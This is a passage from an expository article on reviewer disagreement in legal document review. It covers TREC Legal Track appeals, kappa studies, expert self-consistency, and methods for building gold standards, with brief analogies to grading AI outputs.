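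For some documents they had only the request, which is a single sentence. For others they had five pages of guidelines from the Topic Authority, a lawyer with long experience of e-discovery who had by then spent dozens of hours discussing the request with competing teams. The guidelines listed the activities that counted, such as unusual editing to remove information, and gave examples of relevant messages. At the end, the two students went through batches of documents from both conditions again and judged them together. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, a talk about the experiment, gives these kappas:

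| | Request only | Detailed guidelines | Request only, judged again together | Detailed guidelines, judged again together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toth and Desamito | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Desamito and official answers | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Toth and official answers | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The detailed guidelines barely changed how much the two students agreed with each other. With the guidelines, Desamito agreed more with the official answers and Toth agreed less, but neither change was statistically significant. The official answers included the Topic Authority's rulings on appeals, so the experiment also measured agreement with the person in charge.

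Webber had calculated that 215 documents in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in kappa of 0.23, roughly the gap between some of the earlier studies. The experiment used about 234. A rough 95% interval for the change in the two students' agreement runs from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.16, and it would be wider if it allowed for the similarity between an email and its attachments. A large improvement is therefore unlikely for these two people and this request, but a moderate one is possible. Webber notes that other requests, guidelines and assessors might give different results. He suggests that the guidelines might have failed because a person can't fully put an idea of relevance into writing, or because readers can't keep so many instructions in mind, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

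The joint judgments show that agreement among peers can be a poor measure of agreement with the person in charge. Once Toth and Desamito worked together, they agreed on almost everything, but Toth's agreement with the official answers hardly changed. Desamito's improved significantly, though Webber suspects that Desamito may have just adopted Toth's view. If developers let raters discuss AI outputs before rating them, the raters will also agree more with each other, even if none of them understands the developer's policy any better.

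Webber also compared the students with TREC's official assessors, who were professional reviewers with legal training. Across all the documents for the request, the professionals' kappa with the Topic Authority was 0.32, compared with 0.56 and 0.64 for the students, who used the same guidelines. In the talk, Webber took this as evidence against the belief that only people with legal training can do the work. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because half of the students' documents were relevant, and a balanced sample raises kappa. But about 80% of their documents had been appealed and were presumably harder than average, which would lower kappa, and nobody can tell which effect was larger.

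eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery Trends* raises two practical objections. Two students are a very small sample, and on real projects supervisors refine the instructions as they learn more about the documents, often daily. The blog also quotes a more careful conclusion from Webber, who calls the students' reliability "competitive" with that of the professionals and asks whether care and general reading skills matter more than legal training.

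Instructions seem to help more when they narrow the question. Barnett and Godjevac cite a medical study in which two lung specialists classified patients' smoking status from hospital discharge summaries. Their agreement was 0.93 when they relied only on what the text stated explicitly, but 0.73 when they used their own understanding of it. The stricter rule raises agreement partly by changing the task. If a summary only hints that the patient smokes, both doctors will answer "unknown", and they will agree on an answer that gives little information about the patient. Developers face a similar choice when they have reviewers check an AI answer against a list of facts it should contain, instead of asking which answer is better.

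Continuing contact between reviewers may also help. In a 2002 study that Webber cites, six master's students judged 2,772 TREC documents over six months, with a trial set, corrections and regular meetings. Their kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 among Voorhees's assessors. But the studies differed in other ways, and regular meetings could have raised agreement, as Toth and Desamito's joint review did, without making anyone more accurate.

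### Experience and seniority

Experience within the legal profession also made little difference in *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019). In due diligence, lawyers read a company's contracts before a merger or acquisition to find terms that might cause trouble. Nine legal professionals at Kira Systems, which makes contract analysis software, highlighted passages on five common subjects, such as indemnity and change of control, in 50 short contracts. Four of them had substantial due diligence experience. One of the two researchers also marked the contracts to provide a reference.

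Average kappa was 0.77 among the experienced lawyers and 0.74 among the others, and both groups averaged 0.67 with the reference. Experience therefore made no meaningful difference to agreement with peers or with the reference. All nine reviewers also tended to agree with each other more than with the reference, perhaps because only the researcher who set it could revise earlier decisions.

These kappas are high for legal work. Roegiest and McNulty suggest that a term like "change of control" has a precise legal meaning, so it leaves less room for interpretation than most document requests. They also call their results optimistic, because all the participants knew the company's own definitions. The scoring was also generous, because two people counted as agreeing if their highlighted passages shared any text, even if one had marked a sentence and the other a page.

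The researchers then trained a separate model on each person's highlights and ran the models on 20 new contracts. The models agreed with one another about as well as their trainers had, with average kappas of 0.70 to 0.74, so automating the work did not remove the differences between people. Models trained by experienced lawyers were not substantially better at reproducing their trainers' choices. A grader for AI outputs trained on one expert's judgments may likewise learn that expert's habits along with the expertise.

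Senior lawyers can agree with each other less than junior lawyers do. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had senior lawyers, junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers check ten procurement contracts against a list of standards. They measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely several people's answers rise and fall together. Alpha is 1 when the answers match perfectly and tends to increase with the number of people, so it isn't comparable with kappa. It was 0.72 among the senior lawyers, 0.77 among the juniors and exactly 1 among the outsourced reviewers. The outsourced reviewers may have settled on common answers before submitting them, which would help explain their perfect score.

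Martin and colleagues, who worked for the legal software company Onit, used the senior lawyers' majority answers as the gold standard, although the senior lawyers disagreed among themselves more than the junior lawyers or the outsourced reviewers did. At deciding whether a contract met each standard, the outsourced reviewers had an F1 of 0.87 and the junior lawyers 0.86. The outsourced reviewers were also better at locating the relevant passages, with an F1 of 0.77 to the juniors' 0.67. They cost about $37 a contract, half as much as the juniors, but spent 201 minutes on each one while the juniors spent 56. In this study, the more expensive reviewers matched the senior lawyers no better. But the outsourced reviewers' extra time may have made up for having less legal training, so the study can't show that credentials are worthless.

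### How consistent is one expert?

We can hardly expect a reviewer to match an expert's decisions more reliably than the expert would when repeating the review. In *A Modest Contribution to the Science of Search* (2013), Ralph Losey, an employment lawyer with 33 years of experience in document review, tested his own consistency by searching the same 699,082 Enron documents twice for anything about involuntary terminations. He finished the first search in June 2012 and began the second about seven months later, spending about 52 hours on each. He used predictive coding both times, but also used keywords and other methods in the first search.

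Losey marked 661 documents relevant in the first search and 579 in the second. Only 285 documents were in both sets, an overlap of 30%. Most of the difference arose because he read different documents in each search. Of the 670 documents he marked relevant in only one search, he read just 156 in the other. Among documents he read both times, the overlap was 285 out of 441, or 65%. After he removed duplicates and near duplicates, it was 211 out of 274, or 77%.

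Losey emphasizes the 77% figure, which excludes duplicates. In a comment on Losey's post, Voorhees accepted excluding them on the assumption that Losey had marked copies in bulk, in which case including them would count one change of mind several times. But Losey's software had recorded the 156 inconsistent documents as individually reviewed. If he really made a separate decision about each copy, 65% may be the fairer figure.

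Excluding duplicates, Losey changed his mind about 63 documents. He dropped 32 of them in the second search and added 31, so he had not simply become stricter. He looked at all 63 again and found borderline cases rather than obvious mistakes. His raw agreement with himself was about 98%, mostly because he rejected some 3,000 documents both times.

Losey concluded that a project should use as few reviewers as possible, preferably one expert. Voorhees agreed that this gives the most consistent judgments, but pointed out that a different lawyer, such as the one on the other side, would probably still disagree with some of them. Losey's experiment measured the expert's agreement with himself, on a single subject, and he knew what he was testing. He also recognized some of the documents, though he estimated fewer than 100.

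A second case, with better controls, involves Roger Christman, a senior state archivist in Virginia who had classified 401,960 emails from the administration of former governor Tim Kaine. For *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), he classified a sample of 2,798 again, more than two years after his original review and without seeing his earlier decisions. He contradicted himself on 901 of them and judged those a third time, again blind. The sample was stratified, so 901 out of 2,798 is not an estimate of his rate of inconsistency across the whole collection.

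Christman's overlap with himself was 81% on whether an email was subject to a legal hold, but 64% on whether it was a restricted record and 60% on whether it was a public record (Cormack and Grossman, 2026, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*). People were also inconsistent with themselves in a medical study cited by Barnett and Godjevac. When they assigned diagnosis codes to radiology notes, their agreement was 64% with their own earlier codes and 47% with other people's.

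Ordinary reviewers have usually agreed with an expert less than these two experts agreed with themselves. The 2026 paper by Cormack and Grossman reanalyzes a test that the law firm Redgrave ran on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. Cameron writes in *Gen AI TAR* that the review team had 24 people, whom Cormack and Grossman describe as junior contract lawyers. A subject expert independently reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 responsive. The team had rejected 34% of those 73, and the expert rejected 61% of the sampled documents that the team had marked responsive. The overlap was 32%. These percentages imply that the team had marked about 124 of the 1,000 documents responsive and that its kappa with the expert was about 0.44.

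The team found about 66% of the documents the expert considered responsive, but the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 77%. Responsive documents were also rare, which lowers overlap, so the result is not directly comparable with Losey's or Christman's. Cormack and Grossman add that the team and the expert had different ideas of what counted as responsive, and that disagreement does not make either side's review unreasonable. The test did not measure how closely the team could have matched an expert who had supervised its work from the beginning.

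### Questions with a right answer

None of these studies measured correctness independently of someone's opinion. Wang and Webber count a student's answer as wrong when it differs from a TREC assessor's marking or a Topic Authority's ruling. Webber argues that disagreeing with the Topic Authority is an error in e-discovery, because a senior attorney defines relevance and certifies the result to the court. That standard makes sense for a law firm managing its own review, but it doesn't show whether the senior attorney has misread the request or would rule differently next month.

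A study of legal bills comes closer, because anyone could check compliance with some of the rules. In *Better Bill GPT*, another study from Onit, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) asked people to apply a client's billing guidelines to 50 invoices with 492 line items. Arithmetic or a date is enough to check the caps on expenses, limits on hours and submission deadlines, but the bans on excessive research and on unrelated tasks in a single entry require judgment. The researchers asked separately whether an invoice broke the guidelines and whether the reviewer would actually dispute it, given the client relationship and other practical concerns.

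The reviewers were lawyers with at least five years of experience, less experienced lawyers, and legal operations or finance staff with at least three years of checking invoices. The experienced lawyers did best at deciding whether to approve or dispute an invoice, but they were right only 72% of the time. At identifying the individual charges that broke the rules, the best group of people had an F1 of 43%.

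The answer key was again a human consensus, set by a panel of nine experienced invoice reviewers. A low score could therefore mean that a reviewer missed a clear violation or was more tolerant than the panel. Scoring the caps and deadlines separately would show how much of the gap came from clear mistakes.

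## How is a gold standard made when reviewers disagree?

No simple fact, such as a date, settles whether an email falls within a document request, so somebody has to choose which answers count as correct before anyone can score reviewers or software. That choice matters because reviewers can disagree about many documents. In 2008, the organizers of the TREC Legal Track gave new volunteers 116 documents that earlier volunteers had marked relevant to 12 requests, and the new volunteers marked only 66 of them relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, by Oard, Hedin and colleagues, reports that the new volunteers also accepted 22 of 120 documents that the earlier ones had rejected.

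That year the organizers also rebuilt the track's Interactive Task around a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority. The lawyer could not personally mark thousands of documents, so other people marked them first, and the organizers used appeals to correct the marks.

### How the TREC appeals worked

The procedure had five steps:

1. The Topic Authority explains the request. Each team can use up to ten hours of the lawyer's time to ask questions or get rulings on example documents. The organizers compile the answers into written guidelines for the reviewers.
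2. Each team classifies every document in the collection as relevant or not.
3. The organizers draw a stratified sample. They first sort the collection into groups, called strata, according to which teams submitted each document as relevant. Five submissions give 32 possible combinations. The organizers then sample at random within each stratum, taking proportionally fewer documents from the very large one that no team submitted.
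4. Reviewers mark the sampled documents in batches of about 500. They have the guidelines and can ask the Topic Authority for help.
5. The teams see the markings and appeal those they dispute. The Topic Authority rules once on each appeal, and every marking that nobody appeals stands.

The final markings become the gold standard. To estimate totals for the whole collection, the organizers let each sampled document represent others in its stratum. If they sampled one document in 100 from a stratum, each relevant document in that sample counts as 100.

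In 2008 a team could appeal only if a marking directly contradicted guidance from the Topic Authority, or if reviewers had been plainly inconsistent, for example by marking two copies of a document differently. A team couldn't appeal just because it interpreted an ambiguous request another way. The team had to explain each appeal in writing, and the Topic Authority knew which team had made it.

### What the appeals changed

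In 2008, 22 volunteers, most of them law students, marked 13,339 documents for three requests. The teams appealed 966 of the markings, and the Topic Authorities agreed with them on 762, or 79%. All but 16 of the appeals were about the request for documents on retail marketing campaigns for cigarettes, which had the most teams and the largest sample. Oard and colleagues note that teams used appeals more heavily on this request even after allowing for those differences.

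Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe a larger exercise with seven requests, 11 teams and samples totaling 49,285 documents. Volunteers marked the samples for four requests, and two professional review firms marked the rest. Adding up the appeals listed for each of the 24 submissions gives 3,795, of which 91% succeeded, though some of them challenged the same document. The Topic Authorities reversed 2,652 markings in all. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, give the numbers for each request:

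| Subject of request | Responsive markings reversed | Nonresponsive markings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 363 of 603 (60.2%) | 101 of 5,605 (1.8%) |
| Compliance with an accounting standard | 115 of 1,743 (6.6%) | 469 of 5,462 (8.6%) |
| Financial forecasts | 69 of 131 (52.7%) | 186 of 5,296 (3.5%) |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 50 of 105 (47.6%) | 169 of 7,024 (2.4%) |
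| Energy schedules and bids | 882 of 1,631 (54.1%) | 50 of 4,289 (1.2%) |
| Contacts with financial analysts | 50 of 235 (21.3%) | 0 of 6,860 (0%) |
| Football and gambling on it | 23 of 938 (2.5%) | 125 of 7,377 (1.7%) |
| All requests | 1,552 of 5,386 (28.8%) | 1,100 of 41,913 (2.6%) |

Reviewers rejected almost eight times as many documents as they accepted, so a similar number of mistakes produces a much smaller percentage for rejections. The totals therefore don't mean that reviewers were eleven times as careless when accepting documents as when rejecting them. The percentages also count every unappealed marking as correct, so they are not full error rates.

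Agreement depended heavily on the subject of the request. Reviewers and teams mostly agreed about what counted as a document about football, but on four of the other requests the Topic Authorities reversed about half or more of the responsive markings. A single reviewer could also make a large difference. On the request about prepay transactions, one reviewer accepted 64% of a batch of 501 documents, including some about football, while the average for the other batches was 9%. Hedin and colleagues suspect this reviewer was looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests.

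The organizers left the whole batch out of the final scores. This did not bias the sample because they had assigned documents to batches at random.

### Mistakes that nobody appeals

The procedure works only if teams look for mistakes and report them. On the request about financial analysts, one of the two teams appealed nothing, and the other appealed less than a quarter of the markings it disagreed with. Hedin and colleagues judged that many mistakes probably remained and that nobody should draw conclusions from the scores.

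The next year's results support their caution. The organizers reused the request with a slightly different version of the Enron collection and took the majority view of three reviewers on each sampled document. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, estimate that 866 documents were relevant, counting emails and attachments separately. The 2009 estimate was 15,695 relevant emails, each containing at least one relevant document. For the other six requests, the 2010 estimates were higher than those from 2009, as expected when attachments are counted separately. The 2010 reviewers may have interpreted the request about analysts more narrowly. But about 60 emails wrongly accepted in the 2009 sample could also explain the whole gap, because each email sampled from those no team had submitted represented about 253 emails.

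Even active teams had reason to report only some kinds of mistakes. A team gained if it persuaded the Topic Authority that a document it had submitted was relevant, or that a document it had left out was not. If reviewers wrongly rejected a relevant document that no team had submitted, correcting the mistake would have lowered every team's recall, so no team had a reason to appeal.

The cigarette request, on which the company H5 had the best score, shows the effect. (H5 employed one of the track's organizers, Bruce Hedin, who took no part in its entry.) The appeals raised the number marked relevant from 621 to 822 among 1,100 sampled documents that only H5 had submitted, and reduced it from 111 to 60 among 1,625 that no team had submitted. Both changes helped H5, and both may have been correct, since the Topic Authority agreed to them. But no team had a reason to look for relevant documents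 among the roughly 1,500 unsubmitted ones that reviewers had rejected. If 30 of those, or 2%, were relevant, H5's recall would be 55% rather than the published 62%.

Teams could also choose their appeals strategically. The organizers gave them provisional scores and told them how likely each document was to be sampled, so they could tell which markings affected the scores most. In 2009, teams that appealed a larger share of their disputes tended to gain more (correlation 0.86). On each of the six requests with usable results, the submission with the highest appeal rate also got the highest final F1.

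This doesn't prove that appeals caused these teams to win. Hedin and colleagues point out that a team that understood the Topic Authority well would start with better results and write better appeals. On five of the seven requests, the submission with the highest appeal rate had already agreed most with the reviewers' first markings. One exception was the request about energy schedules, where Equivio, a software company, initially overlapped less with the reviewers than another team did, but won 925 of its 932 appeals and finished first.

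The Topic Authorities also knew that someone had challenged the markings they were ruling on, and they had a written argument for changing each one. Cormack and colleagues report that some participants worried this might sway the rulings. In 2010 the organizers therefore tried blind rulings, in which the Topic Authorities did not know the first marking, the proposed change or whether anyone had appealed. They also ruled on some documents that no team had appealed.

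Under this system, only 38% of appeals succeeded. The requests were new and professional firms did all the first marking, so blind ruling may not explain the whole drop, but the drop suggests that the written arguments had affected earlier rulings. They may have made those rulings better or worse. An argument can help a lawyer find the one relevant line in a long attachment, but it can also persuade them to accept an interpretation that the original guidance doesn't support.

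### Why small error rates matter when relevant documents are rare

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents are relevant, a prevalence of 1%. A reviewer catches 80% of the relevant documents and wrongly accepts 2% of the others:

relevant documents accepted = 0.80 × 100 = 80

nonrelevant documents accepted = 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

share of accepted documents that are relevant = 80 / (80 + 198) = 29%

If these markings become the gold standard, the collection appears to contain 278 relevant documents instead of 100. A perfect system that returned exactly the 100 relevant documents would appear to have a recall of 29%, because the gold standard includes 198 irrelevant documents that the system correctly left out. If half the collection were relevant and the error rates stayed the same, 98% of the documents the reviewer accepted would be relevant.

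With stratified sampling, a single wrong marking can greatly change the estimated number of relevant documents. One of the 2008 requests asked for documents about payments to foreign officials. The organizers sampled 1,250 of about 6.2 million documents that nobody had submitted, so each sampled document represented almost 5,000. The final key counted six of them as relevant, and those six account for about 30,000 of the estimated 45,614 relevant documents in the whole collection. One wrong marking among the six would change that estimate by 11%, but the only team that took part appealed just six markings for the entire request.

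The published 95% interval for that total runs from 20,913 to 70,314. It accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Hedin and colleagues warn that the 2009 intervals have the same limitation, so the true value could lie outside them if markings that nobody appealed are wrong.

A larger sample would reduce random error, but the estimate would still be wrong if reviewers kept making the same mistakes at the same rates. *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposes that the Topic Authority rule on a random sample of the first markings, whether or not anyone has appealed them. The organizers can then estimate how often reviewers are wrong and correct the totals.

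In the example of 10,000 documents, the Topic Authority would check a sample of the 278 documents the reviewer accepted and a sample of the 9,722 the reviewer rejected. With perfect information, the calculation would be:

relevant documents = (278 × 28.8%) + (9,722 × 0.206%) = 80 + 20 = 100

The second percentage is hard to estimate because a sample of 500 rejected documents would contain only one relevant document on average. The estimated total would be 80 if the sample contained none and about 138 if it contained three. The correction removes the systematic error as long as the Topic Authority's own rulings are reliable, but the authority may have to read thousands of documents to make the estimate precise.

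AI developers have the same difficulty when they estimate how often a model does something rare and harmful. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and graders wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be safe, even if the graders catch every dangerous one.

### Ranking systems and certifying a score

An imperfect gold standard can still show which of several systems is best. In 2000, Voorhees compared the markings of three assessors on 48 search topics from TREC. Two assessors' markings overlapped by only 42% to 49% on average, but the search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessor's markings were used as the gold standard.

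This is possible because a change of assessor often affects all systems similarly. For example, if systems A and B each return 100 documents, one assessor might accept 80 of A's and 60 of B's. A stricter assessor might accept half as many from each. Precision would then fall from 80% to 40% for A and from 60% to 30% for B, but A would still be ahead. Voorhees also averaged over many topics, so if an assessor's habits favored different systems on different topics, their effect could cancel out across topics.

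*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes a test of whether this still holds for modern search systems based on neural networks, in which people marked the documents from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track again. The overall ranking of systems was again stable, but the new markings could no longer reliably separate the best ones. Once a system matches the answer key about as well as a second person would, further gains may only mean that it has learned the first assessor's preferences. This problem could become more common as systems improve, because developers mostly want to compare the best ones.

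Rankings are also less reliable when assessors make mistakes that favor particular systems. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) studied large and systematic errors by some assessors and found that average scores were robust but the ranking of systems could change considerably. If a reviewer never opens attachments, for example, a system that is good at finding relevant attachments will score too low against the key. Testing on more documents would not fix this if the same reviewer marked them.

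Statistical significance doesn't protect against this kind of error. In *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues give examples in which one search engine seemed significantly better than another until they corrected the scores for labeling errors. Ordinary significance tests check whether a difference could be due to the choice of topics or documents, but they assume the labels are correct.

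A stable ranking is even weaker evidence that any system is good enough. In 2008 the appeals did not change the order of the submissions on any request. But the published counts for the cigarette request imply that the appeals raised H5's recall from 43% to 62%, its precision from 64% to 81% and its F1 from 51% to 71%. Oard and colleagues give the gain in F1 as 0.277, but their counts imply about 0.19, which agrees with the 38% relative improvement they also report. H5 ranked first both times, so a client choosing a provider would have made the same decision before or after the appeals. But a lawyer who had to tell a court how many relevant documents the search had found would have given very different answers before and after them.

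Developers of AI systems also make both kinds of decision. To choose between two versions of a model, they may only need to know which one graders prefer, provided that the graders' mistakes don't favor one version. But to claim that a model breaks a safety rule in fewer than 1% of conversations, they need an accurate estimate of that rate, and evidence that rankings are stable doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

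### Other ways to settle disagreements

Each method of building an answer key depends on assumptions about why reviewers disagree. Having one person judge everything makes sense when that person has the authority to define the right answer, as a senior litigator does for a client's review. It also gives everyone else a clear target. Voorhees estimated that disagreement between assessors limits a system's F1 to about 65%, realistically. In 2009, three submissions to the Interactive Task scored 80% or more after their teams talked with the Topic Authority, although successful appeals also raised their scores.

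Using a designated judge to settle disagreements assumes that the judge applies the same standard every time. Losey and Christman, the two experts who reviewed the same documents again, both contradicted some of their earlier decisions. A judge also rarely has time to mark a large sample, and can have an interest in the outcome, as Oot did when he ruled on the Verizon documents.

A majority vote doesn't require anyone with special authority. In 2010 the organizers used one in another part of the Legal Track, where three volunteers with legal training marked each sampled document. Voting helps greatly if reviewers make their mistakes independently. For example, if three reviewers each catch 80% of relevant documents and wrongly accept 2% of the others, their majority vote would catch 90% and wrongly accept 0.12%. If 1% of documents are relevant, the share of accepted documents that are relevant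 would rise from 29% with one reviewer to 88% with the majority vote.

Reviewers who share training and instructions may also share mistakes. Suppose half of each reviewer's false acceptances come from the same misleading documents, which all three reviewers wrongly accept. The share of accepted documents that are relevant would then reach only about 47% with a three-person vote, and adding more similar reviewers would raise it only to about 50%. Voting also hides legitimate differences of opinion, since the key treats a document accepted by two of three reviewers the same as one accepted by all three.

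Another method is to have reviewers discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. This works best when one reviewer has overlooked something a colleague can point out, such as a relevant sentence near the end of a contract. It depends on the more accurate reviewer persuading the others, but the more senior or confident one may do so instead. Toth and Desamito, the two students who reviewed TREC documents together, reached almost perfect agreement with each other, but Toth came no closer to the official answers. Recording each reviewer's markings before the discussion preserves evidence of how much they originally disagreed.

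In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a statistical method that estimates each reviewer's reliability without an answer key. In its simplest form, the method assumes that every document has a true label, and that each reviewer accepts a fixed share of the relevant documents and wrongly accepts a fixed share of the nonrelevant ones. The calculation starts with a guess about the labels, usually from a majority vote, and uses it to estimate these two rates for each reviewer. It then uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each document is relevant, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

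The model can overrule a majority. Suppose that 10% of documents are relevant. Reviewer A accepts 90% of relevant documents and 5% of nonrelevant ones, while B and C each accept 60% of relevant documents and 20% of nonrelevant ones. If B and C accept a document that A rejects, the odds that it is relevant are:

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.10 / 0.95) × (0.60 / 0.20) × (0.60 / 0.20) = 0.105

This is a probability of relevance of about 9.5%, so under the model the document is probably nonrelevant, even though two of the three reviewers judged it relevant.

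The basic model assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, and that each reviewer's error rate is the same for easy and difficult documents. If B and C share a misreading of the request, they will often agree, and the model may assign them low error rates and A a high one. The model also cannot represent two reasonable interpretations of the same request, because it assumes that each document has one true label.

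The model also needs enough reviewers marking the same documents. With two reviewers there are five unknowns, the prevalence and two rates for each person. The four possible combinations of markings provide only three independent frequencies, so the data can't determine all five without further assumptions. Three reviewers provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is usually just enough to estimate the rates but not to test whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A fourth reviewer makes some testing possible. If the organizers suspect a shared misreading, a random sample of rulings from the person who defines relevance is more useful, because another reviewer with the same training may make the same mistake.

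## Is the disagreement error, a different threshold or a difference of opinion?

Suppose two reviewers read the same email and only one marks it responsive. One may have made a mistake, such as missing a sentence near the end. They may agree about how relevant the email is but have different thresholds for calling it responsive. Or they may understand the request differently, in which case both would defend their answers after rereading the email.

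The three explanations predict different patterns of disagreement. If slips cause most of it, a careful second reading should remove it, and a third person who knows the request should usually find the answer obvious. If thresholds differ, the disagreement should be one-sided, because the more generous reviewer will mark nearly everything the stricter one marks, plus other documents. If the reviewers interpret the request differently, each will mark documents that the other rejects, and a second reading won't resolve the disagreement.

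Anyone who builds an answer key needs to know why reviewers disagree, because the key can be accurate only if most disputed documents have a right answer.

### Eleven experts and 25 letters

Grossman and Cormack argue that slips explain most of the disagreement. They begin with a game unrelated to documents, in which players look at a picture of 25 capital T's and pick out the ones that are taller than they are wide, without using a ruler. The height and width of every T differ by more than 5%, so a ruler would settle each case. Grossman played, along with ten well-known figures in e-discovery, including Baron, Losey and several judges.

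The eleven players gave nine different sets of answers. Nine of the T's were taller than they were wide, but two players picked none and one picked 22. The most accurate player classified 96% of the T's correctly and the least accurate 48%. On average, a pair of players agreed on 67% of the T's, slightly less than the review teams in the Verizon study agreed on documents.

A question can therefore have a right answer even when agreement on it is low. The game can't show that a document request is a question with a right answer, and Grossman and Cormack don't claim that it does.

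The published answers also follow a pattern that the paper doesn't mention. Nine of the eleven players made selections that fit inside one another. Two picked nothing, two picked the same single T, and the other five picked 6, 8, 10, 16 and 22 T's, each including every T picked by those of the nine who picked fewer. If one player picks ten T's and another picks six, they must disagree about at least four. Across all 55 pairs of players, such differences in the number picked account for 442 of the 452 disagreements.

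The players largely agreed on which T's looked tallest but differed over how tall a T had to look to qualify. In this game a wrong threshold is also an error, because the correct one can be found with a ruler. With documents, a strict reviewer is mistaken only if someone with authority has set the threshold.

### Rereading the overturned markings

Grossman and Cormack re-examined document markings that the TREC Topic Authorities had overturned on appeal in 2009. They took up to 50 documents for each request and each direction of change, 623 in all. Grossman or Cormack read each document alongside the request and the Topic Authority's written guidelines, and marked it responsive, nonresponsive or arguable. "Arguable" meant that informed, reasonable people might disagree.

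Before starting, they set out two hypotheses. If ambiguity caused the disagreement, most of these documents should be arguable. If human error caused it, most should have a clear answer. They expected to find ambiguity, and the result surprised them:

| Topic Authority's ruling | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Changed to nonresponsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

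The sample gave similar weight to requests with many reversals and requests with few. Weighting each request by its number of reversals hardly changes the results. With that weighting, the Topic Authority was clearly right about 88% of the time and clearly wrong about 8%, and 4% of the documents were arguable.

An earlier version of the paper, Grossman and Cormack (2011), *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, reproduces some of the documents. One is an email telling a colleague that he owes $80 for fantasy football. The request named fantasy football, but a contract attorney had marked the email nonresponsive, almost certainly by mistake. In another email, the sender guesses that the recipient watches "that manly Monday night Football". The guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a specific player, team or game, and a reader could argue either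 way about whether this one did.

Another of their clear examples is less convincing. They assert that an email containing the words "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" can only reasonably be judged responsive to the request about destroying documents. The writer doesn't say what will be shredded and could have meant snowboarding. Since the email comes from a bankrupt company's files, the writer more likely meant paper, but a reasonable reviewer could have had doubts.

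The seven Topic Authorities of 2009, the senior lawyers who made the rulings, had a similar impression of the reviewers. In a joint statement that Grossman prepared for the TREC Legal Track, they reported "many flagrant errors" and wondered whether human reviewers could identify relevant documents consistently. But they also described gray areas and wrote that their own view of relevance became more refined during the review. Some teams had based their appeals on black-and-white rules that ignored refinements the lawyers had given other teams. So some people were working from an older or cruder definition of relevance than others, which is different from being careless.

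### How far the rereading supports the claim

The guidelines had already settled many questions that lawyers might disagree about. For instance, they excluded documents that were only about other sports. The football request covers gambling on football "and related activities", so a lawyer who had seen only the request might reasonably accept an email about betting on baseball. Under the guidelines, accepting that email was an error. The rereading can't show whether another senior lawyer would have written the same guidelines.

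The way the documents were selected is a bigger problem. Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012), in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, object that the teams appealed only markings they considered inarguably wrong. This could make arguable disagreements look rarer than they are. Suppose reviewers and teams disagree about 1,000 documents, and half are clear errors by the reviewers and half are arguable. If the teams appeal 90% of the clear errors and 10% of the arguable markings, the Topic Authority sees 450 clear errors and 50 arguable markings. If the Topic Authority reverses all of the clear errors and half of the arguable markings, 25 of the 475 reversals, or about 5%, are arguable. That is close to what Grossman and Cormack found, although half of all the disagreements in this example are arguable.

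Nobody knows how selective the teams were in their appeals. Grossman and Cormack assume that teams mostly agreed with the markings they didn't appeal, since they had the opportunity and the incentive to appeal. But the teams on the request about financial analysts didn't appeal most of the markings they disagreed with. Grossman and Cormack also point out that every stage of selection favored controversial documents. That is true compared with the whole collection, where most documents are easy to reject, but the appeals probably favored the clear cases among all the documents on which people disagreed.

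Both authors had also taken part in the exercise, as they acknowledge. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying documents, and Cormack had competed in the 2009 track. They don't describe the main rereading as blind, and a Topic Authority had overruled a reviewer on every document in it, so a reader who knew the ruling also knew the reviewer's answer. However, Cormack found the Topic Authority clearly right in 90% of the cases he read from Grossman's request, about the same as for the other six lawyers. He and Grossman also published the documents so that others could check their judgments.

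Grossman and Cormack ran one blind test. Cormack had read 100 of Grossman's reversals and called one clearly wrong and nine arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again, in random order and without seeing any earlier marking. She repeated five of her rulings, changed three and called two documents arguable. The three she changed were all documents that she had rejected in 2009 and now accepted, as the first reviewer had.

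These were contested documents, so the test is weak evidence of how reliable Grossman was on ordinary ones. It is better evidence about the category "arguable". Cormack called nine of the ten documents arguable and Grossman called two arguable, and they agreed on only one. Neither called a document clearly responsive that the other called clearly nonresponsive. Still, the share of arguable documents depends on one reader's idea of a reasonable argument, and Grossman didn't reread the 90 documents that Cormack had considered clear.

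The rereading is good evidence that first-pass reviewers made many plain mistakes in applying written guidelines. To support the broader conclusion that the vast majority of disagreement comes from human error, a study would need a random sample of all disagreements and at least two independent readers who didn't know the earlier markings.

### The case for a continuum

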